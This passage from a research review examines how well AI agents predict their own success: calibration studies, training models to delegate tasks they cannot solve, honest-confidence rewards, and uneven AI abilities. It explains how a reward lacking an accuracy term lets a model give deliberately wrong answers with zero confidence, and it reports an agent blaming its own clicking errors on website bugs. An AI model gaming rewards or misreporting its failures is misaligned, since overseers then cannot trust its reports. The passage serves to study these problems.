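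Combining the estimates from before and after the work did not avoid the problem. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, but the AUROC was 0.57. Taking the higher gave an AUROC of 0.68 but increased overconfidence. Claude showed the same pattern. A cautious rule can therefore reduce calibration error while making the estimates less useful for choosing which patches to send to a person.

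Agreement between models from different companies was also very weak evidence of success. Before the work, all three models agreed on 87% of the tasks about whether the attempt would succeed, using an estimate of 50% as the dividing line, but only 13% of these shared judgments were right. After a search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those judgments were right.

### Newer models

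In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) mainly study how well agents manage their running time, but in preliminary experiments they also had agents score their own work out of 100. The tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation, and hidden tests give the real score. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 65% on the tests and GPT-5.5 61%, and both overrated themselves by about 20 points. The scores they gave themselves were often near 80 and had little relation to their real scores.

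Of two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated its work, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave marks in the mid-90s to several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

This reversal may reflect higher scores rather than better self-knowledge. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on these tasks, so an agent that always estimated its score at 85% would look overconfident with Opus 4.8's results and underconfident with Opus 5's. On one very hard task, rebuilding the PHP programming language, both newer models lowered their estimates only to about 70%, while their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

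A model that predicts about the same running time for most tasks can appear well calibrated by chance. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most ProgramBench tasks. Opus 4.8 looked accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) provides some evidence on GPT-6 Astra from robotics. Agents write code that makes a robot handle objects, and are supposed to finish by reporting whether they succeeded. Astra, working through OpenAI's coding software, Codex, did this in 72 of 75 attempts. Opus 5, working through Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, did it in 54 of 75. Astra also correctly reported the outcome more often, including on attempts that had failed. Part of this advantage comes from Astra making more reports, since some attempts ran out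 of budget before the agent could report. Both studies concern finished work, and neither shows how well the newest models can choose tasks in advance.

### Why does seeing more of the work not help?

In some kinds of work, agents can predict success better at the end of a run than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on research questions, many of which required long web searches. The agents stated their confidence with every tool call. Halfway through a run, no signal the researchers tried, including stated confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the last step, stated confidence reached 0.85.

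The agents' final confidence was useful for detecting failures. Treating confidence below 80% as a sign of failure caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the runs it flagged had failed. When the same rule was applied halfway through, only 68% of the runs it flagged went on to fail. The agents were very overconfident at both points. Their average confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

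Li and colleagues attribute the weak mid-task signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of their three sets of questions, the agent gave up a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 times per run. Confidence in a search that the agent will soon abandon does little to predict whether the final answer will be correct. If this explanation is right, confidence should predict success better after the last change of direction. Its correlation with success was below 0.15 in the five steps before that change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 in the five steps after.

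If this explanation is right, estimates should also be better where early steps commit an agent to a path. Terminal commands leave lasting changes, and agents changed direction less often in terminal tasks. For three models tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

However, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* distinguishes three possible reasons for a high AUROC during a task: the predictor may be picking up that the task is easy, that the attempt is going well, or that the run is near its end. In its recordings of a small agent doing household, text-adventure and shopping tasks, a predictor that used only the step number and the output length reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. Some of the final 0.85 in the research tasks may similarly come from obvious signs, such as a long search that has found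 nothing. An agent that acts on such signs can still hand off the right tasks. But to decide whether to continue an attempt or start again, it needs to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is harder.

Changes of direction can't explain why Kaddour's reviewers sorted finished patches so badly, because the agent had already stopped working on them. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer judges a finished patch by how plausible it looks and no longer takes into account how hard the task is. The average estimates fit this explanation. Claude's rose from 17% when the work was three-quarters done to 61% for the finished patch, and GPT's rose from 47% to 73%, although the later reviewers had different instructions and saw different material. If the explanation is right, searching for bugs should improve sorting. It seemed to for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT, so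 the evidence somewhat supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

Models might also be overconfident because they favour their own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct on average, and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment, so both models may have preferred its patches because they were better. Both were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

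A third explanation is that the reviewers could read the patch but not run it, so they had no new facts to go on, whereas the terminal agents saw the output of their own commands. This would explain much of the gap in AUROC between the reviewers (0.51 to 0.58) and the terminal agents (0.79 to 0.87). But Barkan's agents could run code too, and most showed no significant improvement in sorting by the end. Running code may help only when the agent's own checks cover what the hidden tests examine. A direct test would be to give the same patches to two groups of reviewers and let only one group run them.

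Models may also fail to use the evidence available to them. *Blind Spots* had each model choose the attempt most likely to be correct from 32 that Qwen3.5-9B had made at the same task. On TBLite, choosing at random would have been right 42% of the time, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have been right 85% of the time. Qwen's choices were right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. All the models read the same logs, so the logs contained evidence that Qwen missed. On one task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had passed.

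Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. They summarise an agent's whole run as a set of measurements and give these to a simple statistical model. On eight benchmarks, this model was better calibrated than strong alternatives and better at separating successful runs from failed ones. The record of a run can therefore contain more information about whether it succeeded than the agent's own estimate does.

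### Beyond coding benchmarks

The largest studies of agents' confidence use programming tasks, where automatic tests determine success. Many other tasks have no such test. A market analysis or a legal memo can be partly right, and reviewers may disagree about it, so it is unclear what to compare an agent's 70% estimate of success with. Li and colleagues extend the evidence to research questions, but these also have known answers.

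An agent's success also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Qwen3.5-9B solved 43% of the TBLite tasks with one harness and 25% with another. The prompt for its estimates described the setup only as "a terminal environment", so the same estimate would have been 18 points further off with the second harness. A developer who changes a model's harness would need to measure its confidence again.

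It is also unclear how well people would predict their own success on these tasks. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their long coding tasks, because paying programmers to attempt hundreds of them would have cost far more than giving people a trivia test. They note that Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues found that language models sorted their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better.

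## Can a model be trained to know its own limits?

More training might correct the overconfidence of language models and agents. But the same network solves the tasks and predicts whether it can solve them, so training that improves its predictions may also change which tasks it can solve.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 mathematics questions. A developer labels those 60 "keep" and the other 40 "hand off", then trains the model until it reproduces every label. If the training also damages the model's mathematical ability, so that it now solves only 20 of the questions, it will still keep the same 60 and fail at least 40 of them. Its decisions will still match the old labels perfectly, so the developer will find the problem only by retesting the model's ability after training.

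### Learning to choose between solving and delegating

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, made this second measurement part of their method. They trained six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from OLMo2, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths or science questions. They first confirmed that asking models to choose which questions to keep does not work well. Every model they tried without this training, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, kept more of 490 maths questions than it solved.

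To create the labels, each model attempted every training question five times. In maths, where a lucky guess is unlikely, one right answer in five was enough for the label "solve". The science questions had about ten options each, so they needed three right answers for the same label, and the options were reshuffled for each attempt. Each model then learned to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question itself or delegate it to a stronger model.

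Yang and colleagues compared two ways of teaching this choice, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In one version of fine-tuning, the model learned to output only the label. In two others, it learned to output an explanation and then the label. The model itself wrote the explanations for one of these versions, and a much larger model wrote them for the other. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not.

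The reinforcement learning compared 16 decisions on the same question and strengthened those that scored above the group's average. If all 16 are the same, none scores above the average, so there is nothing to strengthen. This was a problem for the untrained Qwen3 models, which almost always chose to solve the question. Their training therefore began with questions on which the 16 decisions differed. After training with this warm-up, Qwen3-8B chose to solve 426 of the 490 maths test questions, compared with 484 without it, and chose much more accurately.

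Accuracy is a poor measure of these choices, because a model that solves most questions can score well by never delegating. Yang and colleagues use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". For each decision, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of times the model was right when it made that decision, and recall R is the share of times it made that decision when it should have. A perfect score is 1. For Qwen3-4B in maths, always solving scores 0.43 and choosing at random scores 0.47.

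After training, each model again attempted the test questions five times so that its decisions could be compared with its new abilities. The figures are averages over the six models. "Ability retained" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before it.

| | Macro F1, maths | Macro F1, science | Ability retained, maths | Ability retained, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 100% |
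| Fine-tuning on labels only | 0.48 | 0.39 | 33.7% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the model's own explanations | 0.71 | 0.61 | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning with a larger model's explanations | 0.71 | 0.62 | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.64 | 100.8% | 102.0% |

Label-only fine-tuning affected several models in the way described in the example at the start of this section. As Qwen3-4B trained on science, its decisions matched the original labels more closely but its actual abilities less closely, because those abilities were collapsing. The damage varied widely. In maths, OLMo2-7B kept 2.1% of its ability, while Qwen3-8B kept 89.2% and chose almost as well as it did after reinforcement learning (0.76 compared with 0.77).

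Protecting the model's abilities during fine-tuning did not remove the advantage of reinforcement learning. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, preserved about 99–100% of ability in two Qwen3 models. But their macro F1 in maths was 0.73 and 0.62, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. A separate classifier using the unchanged model's activations reached 0.70 and 0.71. In science, the advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning with explanations was much smaller, and it disappeared for the largest model, Qwen3-14B.

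Gains on some questions could offset losses on others and still give an average of 100%. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the five-attempt labels before and after reinforcement learning for two models on maths and coding. The labels changed for 4.5% of the questions. About 5.4% would have changed if an unchanged model had been measured twice, because five attempts do not always give the same result. The test could have missed an additional change of 2 to 3 percentage points, but it would have detected a collapse.

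### What the trained choice is good for

The maths test mixed easy school problems, harder competition problems and very hard ones from AIME, an American competition. A model could do well by recognising the source of each question. To check this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source, so that the model still delegated the same number of AIME problems, but different ones. For Qwen3-4B, macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Random choice scored 0.47, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement over chance came from telling the sources apart, and the rest from telling questions apart within a source.

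The choice carried over to new material to some extent. On Omni-MATH, which was not used in training, Qwen3-4B kept 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. Yang and colleagues also gave 722 Python programming problems to models trained only on maths or science. Macro F1 rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. Before training, these models had delegated at most two of the 722 problems.

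The trained models still kept too many problems. After training on maths, Qwen3-4B kept 92% of the programming problems, although it solved only 68% of all the programming problems on a single attempt. It solved just 20% of the problems it delegated, so it was usually right to delegate them, but it also failed 28% of those it kept.

In maths, the trained choice did slightly better than checking whether five answers agreed (0.80 against 0.78 for Qwen3-4B), and it needed about 150 tokens of explanation instead of five full solutions. In science, checking agreement did clearly better (0.75 against 0.64). If attempts take little compute, comparing several answers may still be the better way to find out what a model can't do.

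Yang and colleagues also used the trained models in a cascade, passing the maths questions they delegated to Qwen3-235B.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Same number of questions passed on at random | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trained choice | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Large model alone | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The 1.7B model passed 96 of the 490 questions (about 20%) to the large model, which closed half the accuracy gap between the two models. The 4B model passed along 73 questions (15%), which closed about two-thirds of its gap with the large model.

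However, a router that gets only one answer per question needs different labels. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a maths problem, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of solving it at least once in five attempts. The problem will usually get the label "solve", even though a single attempt will usually fail.

The labels also don't reflect whether the larger model can do any better. In a test on science questions, Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49.1% of attempts. Passing those to Qwen3-32B would have raised accuracy by 29.9 percentage points, and both models failed on the other 19.2 points. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a different reward, which was p for keeping a question and q − f for delegating it, where p and q are the small and large models' chances of success, estimated from five attempts each, and f is a fee. Learning to defer makes the same comparison. Training with this reward routed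 questions better than the other practical methods they tried, but with high fees the model learned never to delegate, partly because its decisions again varied too little for it to learn from.

### Does the model learn about itself?

As with untrained confidence signals, good choices may reflect only how hard a question is for language models in general. To test this, Yang and colleagues brought in an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, and let it and the Qwen models attempt each of the 722 programming problems 32 times. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities go together after allowing for a third. With d for the decision to keep a problem, o for the model's own success rate and u for the unrelated model's, the formula is

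r(d, o | u) = [ r(d, o) − r(d, u) · r(o, u) ] / √( [1 − r(d, u)²] · [1 − r(o, u)²] ).

The partial correlation was 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success after controlling for the model's own. Yang and colleagues also tried a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE solved least often. Its macro F1 was 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the trained model's, even though the rule used the results of 32 attempts and the trained model had only read the problem.

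This is evidence of knowledge specific to the model, but one unrelated model's success is a weak measure of general difficulty. Suppose a trained model responds only to general difficulty, and its decisions correlate at 0.4 with how easy a problem is. Suppose its own success correlates at 0.9 with general ease and OLMoE's at 0.7, and the two success rates have nothing else in common. Then its decisions correlate at 0.36 with its own success and 0.28 with OLMoE's, and the two success rates correlate at 0.63. The partial correlations are 0.25 with the model's own success and 0.07 with OLMoE's, well within the ranges that Yang and colleagues found. These figures are invented, but the same result could arise without any self-knowledge if OLMoE's success tracks difficulty less closely than the model's own. Averaging the success rates of many unrelated models would make a stronger test.

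Yang and colleagues also paired one model's decisions about which questions to keep with the answers of a model of a different size. Trained Qwen3-1.7B kept 78.5% of the questions, close to its accuracy of 78.2%. When it used the 8B model's decisions instead, the share it kept exceeded its accuracy by 11 percentage points. This gap averaged 4.9 points when the decisions and answers came from the same model and 7.2 when they came from different ones. But the 4B and 8B models had smaller gaps with the 1.7B model's decisions (3 to 4 points) than with their own (7 points), so the 1.7B model may simply have learned to be more cautious. Yang and colleagues call the test only suggestive because it compares how many questions each model keeps, not which ones.

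Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. When the predictor was shown the answer it was judging, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. Without the answer, they were about equally good at predicting either model's success. For example, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

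The second comparison is less informative than it looks. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either trained predictor. If neither predictor learned much about which questions Llama would get right, their similar accuracy doesn't show whether Llama had useful information about itself. But Xiao and colleagues report similar results with untrained models and other model families, so their case doesn't rest on this comparison alone.

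After training on the past answers of eight models, each marked right or wrong, Qwen3-8B could predict whether a model's answer was correct once the model had given it. For Llama3.1-8B, this general predictor reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a predictor trained only on Llama3.1-8B's own record. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. The general predictor also worked on models that were not part of its training. It worked less well on new kinds of question, but checking 5% of the new questions was enough to correct its calibration.

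The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues' labels record a model's successes and failures, so a model trained on them can learn its own particular weaknesses as an outside observer would, without examining itself. A direct test would be to train an unrelated model on Qwen's labels, using the same reinforcement learning, and see whether it predicts Qwen's success as well as Qwen does.

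For kinds of task with good records, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because either predictor can identify which tasks to hand off. It matters more for kinds of task without records, where an observer that relies on them has little evidence, but a model with real access to its own limits might still detect that a task is beyond it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of training a model to make a yes-or-no choice, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one to give an answer and then state its confidence s, a number from 0 to 1. Ordinary reasoning training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence. Their reward subtracts a Brier score:

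reward = a − (s − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s².

The average reward is highest when s = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. It then equals p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

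A reward can easily lack the second property. If the reward were only −(s − a)², a model could get the maximum by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive with the Brier score, but not with the logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest probabilities. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has probability p of being right, given with honest confidence, gets an average reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19 (with natural logarithms), while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The honest answer has the higher average reward only when p is above about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that other scores can work too if their penalties are bounded.

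They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, training one version on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several passages) and another on maths. For the HotpotQA version, they removed some of the necessary passages from many questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence to answer. The table compares their reward with the ordinary one on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

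| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other questions, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other questions, calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When models were trained and tested on maths, calibration error was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one, and accuracy was almost the same. The improvement came mainly from the reward. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

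Here, penalising wrong answers made the model better at telling which questions it could answer, including unfamiliar kinds of question, rather than only more cautious. But the ordinarily trained model had never practised stating its confidence, so practice may explain part of the difference.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the ordinarily trained model's answers. It was better at telling right maths answers from wrong ones than the model trained with the calibration reward, which judged its own answers (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), but worse on unfamiliar questions (0.55 against 0.60). After HotpotQA training, the self-judging model was better on both. Its advantage on unfamiliar questions could mean that models benefit from judging their own answers, but it could also have other causes, such as the model having to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves.

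A short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning raised the maths AUROC to 0.78 as well. But it cut accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. A developer who tested only maths would have missed this trade-off, which Yang and colleagues also found.

Even the best of these models were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues found one sign of this that requires no answer key. If only one of several answers can be right, a model's confidence in each of them should add up to at most 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar questions they were often higher. A total above 100% means the model is overconfident in at least one answer, but it doesn't show which one, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer would pass this check.

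### Charging for help

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, avoided measuring in advance which questions a model can answer. Their model could search Wikipedia before answering, and the training made each unnecessary search cost something. The model attempted each question several times. If the most economical correct attempt used n searches, then an attempt with m searches earned

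reward = a × λ^(m − n),

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is a number below 1. With λ = 0.5, a right answer after one search earns half as much as usual if another attempt was right without searching. A stricter version pays nothing in that case. The model should therefore learn to search only when its memory is not enough. To turn it into a system that abstains, a developer removes the search engine and treats any request to search as "I don't know".

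With the strict reward, Qwen2.5-3B answered 36% of the questions in the Natural Questions collection from memory and got 57% of these right. A version trained without search got only 26% of all the questions right, so the model that could search had picked out questions it was much more likely to know. It searched on the rest and got 56% of them right. Its overall accuracy was 56.4%, almost as high as the 57.3% of a model that searched every time.

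Used as an abstainer, the model declined 85% of the questions that the original model had always got wrong and 19% of those it had always got right. A method that trained directly on lists of known and unknown questions did slightly better, declining 85% and 13%. When Gul and colleagues trained their model on HotpotQA and tested it on unfamiliar questions from Natural Questions, it did worse on both measures, declining 80% of the unknown questions and 28% of the known ones.

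A better helper can make this kind of training fail. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer, every training run ended with the model asking for help on every question. The reward still favoured answering known questions from memory, but always asking was an easy strategy to discover, and the model never learned a better one. Some runs with the ordinary search engine also ended with the model always or never searching if it hadn't first had a warm-up with examples that used different numbers of searches. Yang and colleagues' models needed a warm-up for much the same reason. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen choices that a model sometimes makes.

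Some untrained models also ask for help too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models consult an expert in exchange for a points penalty. At the highest penalty, asking always lowered the score, even when the expert was right and the model would have been wrong. The models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. Fine-tuning recovered 59% to 87% of the points lost through bad choices on new questions within the training range, but it made the models less consistent between situations in which asking was worth the same on average. In a separate task, letting an outside program decide when to ask raised scores without changing the models' answers.

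### Larger models, longer tasks and answers nobody can check

The reinforcement-learning results all come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Within the Qwen3 family, Yang and colleagues' method worked less well on larger models. Macro F1 fell from 0.80 for the 1.7B model to 0.75 for the 14B model in maths, and from 0.67 to 0.57 in science. Larger models fail less often, which makes their failures harder to pick out and may explain part of the fall. They also gave the training less to learn from, because their 16 decisions on each question differed less often. The 1.7B model's decisions differed on 544 of the 2,260 maths training questions, and the 14B model's on only 148. A frontier model that almost always chooses to solve might give differing decisions on even fewer questions, though nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

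None of these experiments trained agents on long tasks. Five attempts at each of 2,260 questions come to 11,300 attempts. These are quick for school maths, but if each took an agent an hour, they would take about 470 days of running time in total. Repeating any of them to check that the agent had kept its abilities would add to that. Training on fewer tasks would take less time but make it easier to miss a narrow weakness. It is unclear how often a developer would have to repeat the training, since every later change to the model may shift its abilities again.

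All three kinds of reward also depend on graded answers, so for work such as legal memos a developer would have to use human graders or another model. The model being trained would then learn to predict the grader's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If the model and the grader both rated the same kind of bad argument as sound, the training would reward the model for being confident in it.

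## How uneven are AI abilities, and can the weak spots be predicted?

Training a model on its own record helps only with the kinds of task in that record, so a developer first needs some idea of where the model is weak. This is difficult because AI systems also fail on tasks that people don't find hard. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and lowered it on others that looked similar. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, add that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it.

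Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives examples from models that newer ones have since replaced. Several could answer about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Google's Gemini ran an online shop and sold some merchandise, then wrote a blog post about technical bugs, such as a publish button that didn't respond. One bug was real, but the other problems occurred because Gemini kept clicking in the wrong place, and an agent that mistakes its own errors for website bugs has no reason to hand the clicking to anyone else.

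### Measuring unevenness against people

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose an index of jaggedness. For each task they compare the model's score x with the average human score μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely people's scores vary):

z = (x − μ)/σ.

They then limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman result can't swamp the rest. The index is the standard deviation of these values over N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

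J = √( Σ (z − z̄)² / N ).

A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below, has an index of 0. People are uneven too, so a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths differs from theirs.

The worked example compares two versions of Gemini on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

| | Model's score | Human average | Human standard deviation | z |
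|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maths | 13.20 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, puzzles | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8 points | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, maths | 14.25 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, puzzles | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z values. It comes to 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model looks smoother.

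Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to show much more. AIME has 15 questions, so even a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to that ceiling, so a large improvement on the puzzles was almost certain to lower the index. The human groups also differ, because the maths scores are relative to experts. Against average adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths result might well reach the limit of 3, and the index would then be 2.01 with no change in the model. If a second maths test with a z of 1.99 replaced the puzzles, the index would be 0.

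Testing more tasks would help, but someone still has to choose them. Morris and colleagues note that frameworks from psychology list about ten to twenty broad abilities, which is easy to take in but can hide a narrow weakness. Lists of work skills are much more detailed, and one European list has about 14,000 entries, too many to test or read easily. On any of these lists, the score for each entry is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show unevenness within the entry.

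The units also cause a problem when choosing which tasks to hand off. Suppose people count line crossings correctly 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that is right 96% of the time gets a z of −3. On the puzzles, where people vary far more, a model that fails every one gets only −2.82. The index measures how much a model differs from people, which is useful for warning users that their intuitions may mislead them, but a system deciding what to hand off needs an estimate of its own chance of success on each task, regardless of how well people do.

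### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans, an economist, models the unevenness between neighbouring tasks that an average hides. Imagine all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers wander randomly between those points. The expected squared error is therefore zero at each known point and largest halfway between two of them. At a distance s from one end of a gap of length X, it is

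s(X − s)/X.

The error is 4 × 4/8 = 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8, and 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2. The average error over a whole gap of length X is X/6, so it grows in proportion to the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans between them alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

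0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Because of the inspection paradox, a test that samples each gap equally often makes the AI look more reliable than it is for someone whose tasks fall anywhere on the line. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the typical task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap, and its expected squared error is twice that of a task in a gap of average length.

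The result depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line, which may not be true. People probably ask most often about subjects with plenty of training text. If 80% of the walker's steps fell on the short spans, the walker would experience an average span of only 3.2 metres, and a test that counted each span once would give too pessimistic a result. The paradox is therefore a stronger warning for people with unusual tasks than for the average user.

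Gans treats scaling, meaning more data, computing power or engineering effort, as adding known points. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still covers 80% of the distance on the 4-metre spans, and the average span the walker experiences, 3.4 metres, is still 36% above the plain average of 2.5. The relative unevenness of the gaps hasn't changed, because they all shrank by the same factor.

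Serious failures can become rarer as the number of known points grows. Suppose the known points are scattered at random, the average gap is 1, and the AI is unreliable in gaps longer than 4. By Gans's formula, 9.2% of tasks fall in such gaps. Doubling the number of known points cuts that to 0.3%. The remaining weak spots do less damage overall but are harder to find by trial and error, since a tester would meet one about every 330 tasks instead of every 11.

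Adding known points in the widest gaps helps more than adding them everywhere. On a bridge with one 2-metre span and one 8-metre span, a new pylon in the middle of the longer span lowers the experienced average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the shorter span lowers it only to 6.6. The plain average falls to 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer who relies on it has no reason to start with the longer span.

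### What it is worth to see the gaps

Knowing where the gaps are can make an unreliable AI useful without improving the AI. In Gans's model, the value of using the AI on a task is 1 minus the squared error divided by q, where q is larger when errors do little harm or are easy to catch. The value of not using it is 0. If q is 1, the value of using the AI is 1 minus the squared error.

| What the user can see | What the user does | Average payoff per task |
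|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Uses the AI for everything | −0.13 |
| Nothing | Never uses the AI | 0 |
| Which spans are short | Uses the AI on short spans only | 0.13 |
| The expected error at every point | Also uses the AI near the ends of long spans | 0.24 |

The first figure is 1 − 6.8/6, and the third is a fifth of 1 − 2/6. A user who can't locate the pylons should stay off this bridge, although a fifth of it is safe throughout. If the AI could locate them, it could keep the safe tasks and hand off the rest. This is the value of discrimination, as defined in the first section. Gans proves that the benefit of locating the gaps shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable, because there are fewer bad tasks to avoid.

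In practice, users don't know in advance which tasks an AI can do reliably, so they have to try tasks and check the results. From each check they learn about similar tasks but little about different ones. Gans considers a user who always tests the task they are least sure about. After an initial period, the greatest uncertainty remaining about any task is at most proportional to γ/t, where t is the number of tests and γ is the most information that t tests could provide. The more ways in which tasks can differ, the faster γ grows and the more slowly the bound falls. Under one standard assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many tests when tasks differ in two ways, 64 times as many when they differ in ten, and 2,048 times as many when they differ in twenty.

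The theorem shows that uncertainty falls at least this fast. Gans calls this a speed limit on learning, but the theorem doesn't rule out faster learning. The guarantee becomes very weak for open-ended work, where tasks differ in many ways. In a narrow workflow with fixed templates, a user or a system could find the weak spots fairly quickly. The strategy also requires testing tasks that may well go wrong, which is acceptable for a draft email but not for a patient's treatment.

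### Why the gaps are where they are

Toner links the unevenness to how well developers can check a model's work. Reinforcement learning works very well when there is a reliable way to score attempts, which is why models have improved so quickly at maths and coding. Other tasks have no reliable scoring method. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear. Planning a child's summer camps isn't intellectually demanding, but it means weighing dates, friends and reviews, and it is hard to say exactly what a program should reward.

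Another explanation is that models lack data on some subjects. Gans lists specialised technical writing, minority languages and company-specific formats among the gaps developers could fill. Morris and colleagues suggest that both factors may matter. More or different training text might make a model's abilities more even, while reinforcement learning or fine-tuning towards specific goals might make them more jagged. They propose testing this conjecture by measuring the index at several stages of training.

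The two explanations predict different weak spots. If rewards matter most, models should be weakest at work that is hard to check, even if people have written a lot about it. If data matter most, models should be weakest on obscure subjects, even where a program could mark the answers. Researchers could help test which matters more by training models on obscure tasks that a program can mark. If models became good at these tasks after a little rewarded practice, the lack of text about them would not be much of an obstacle.

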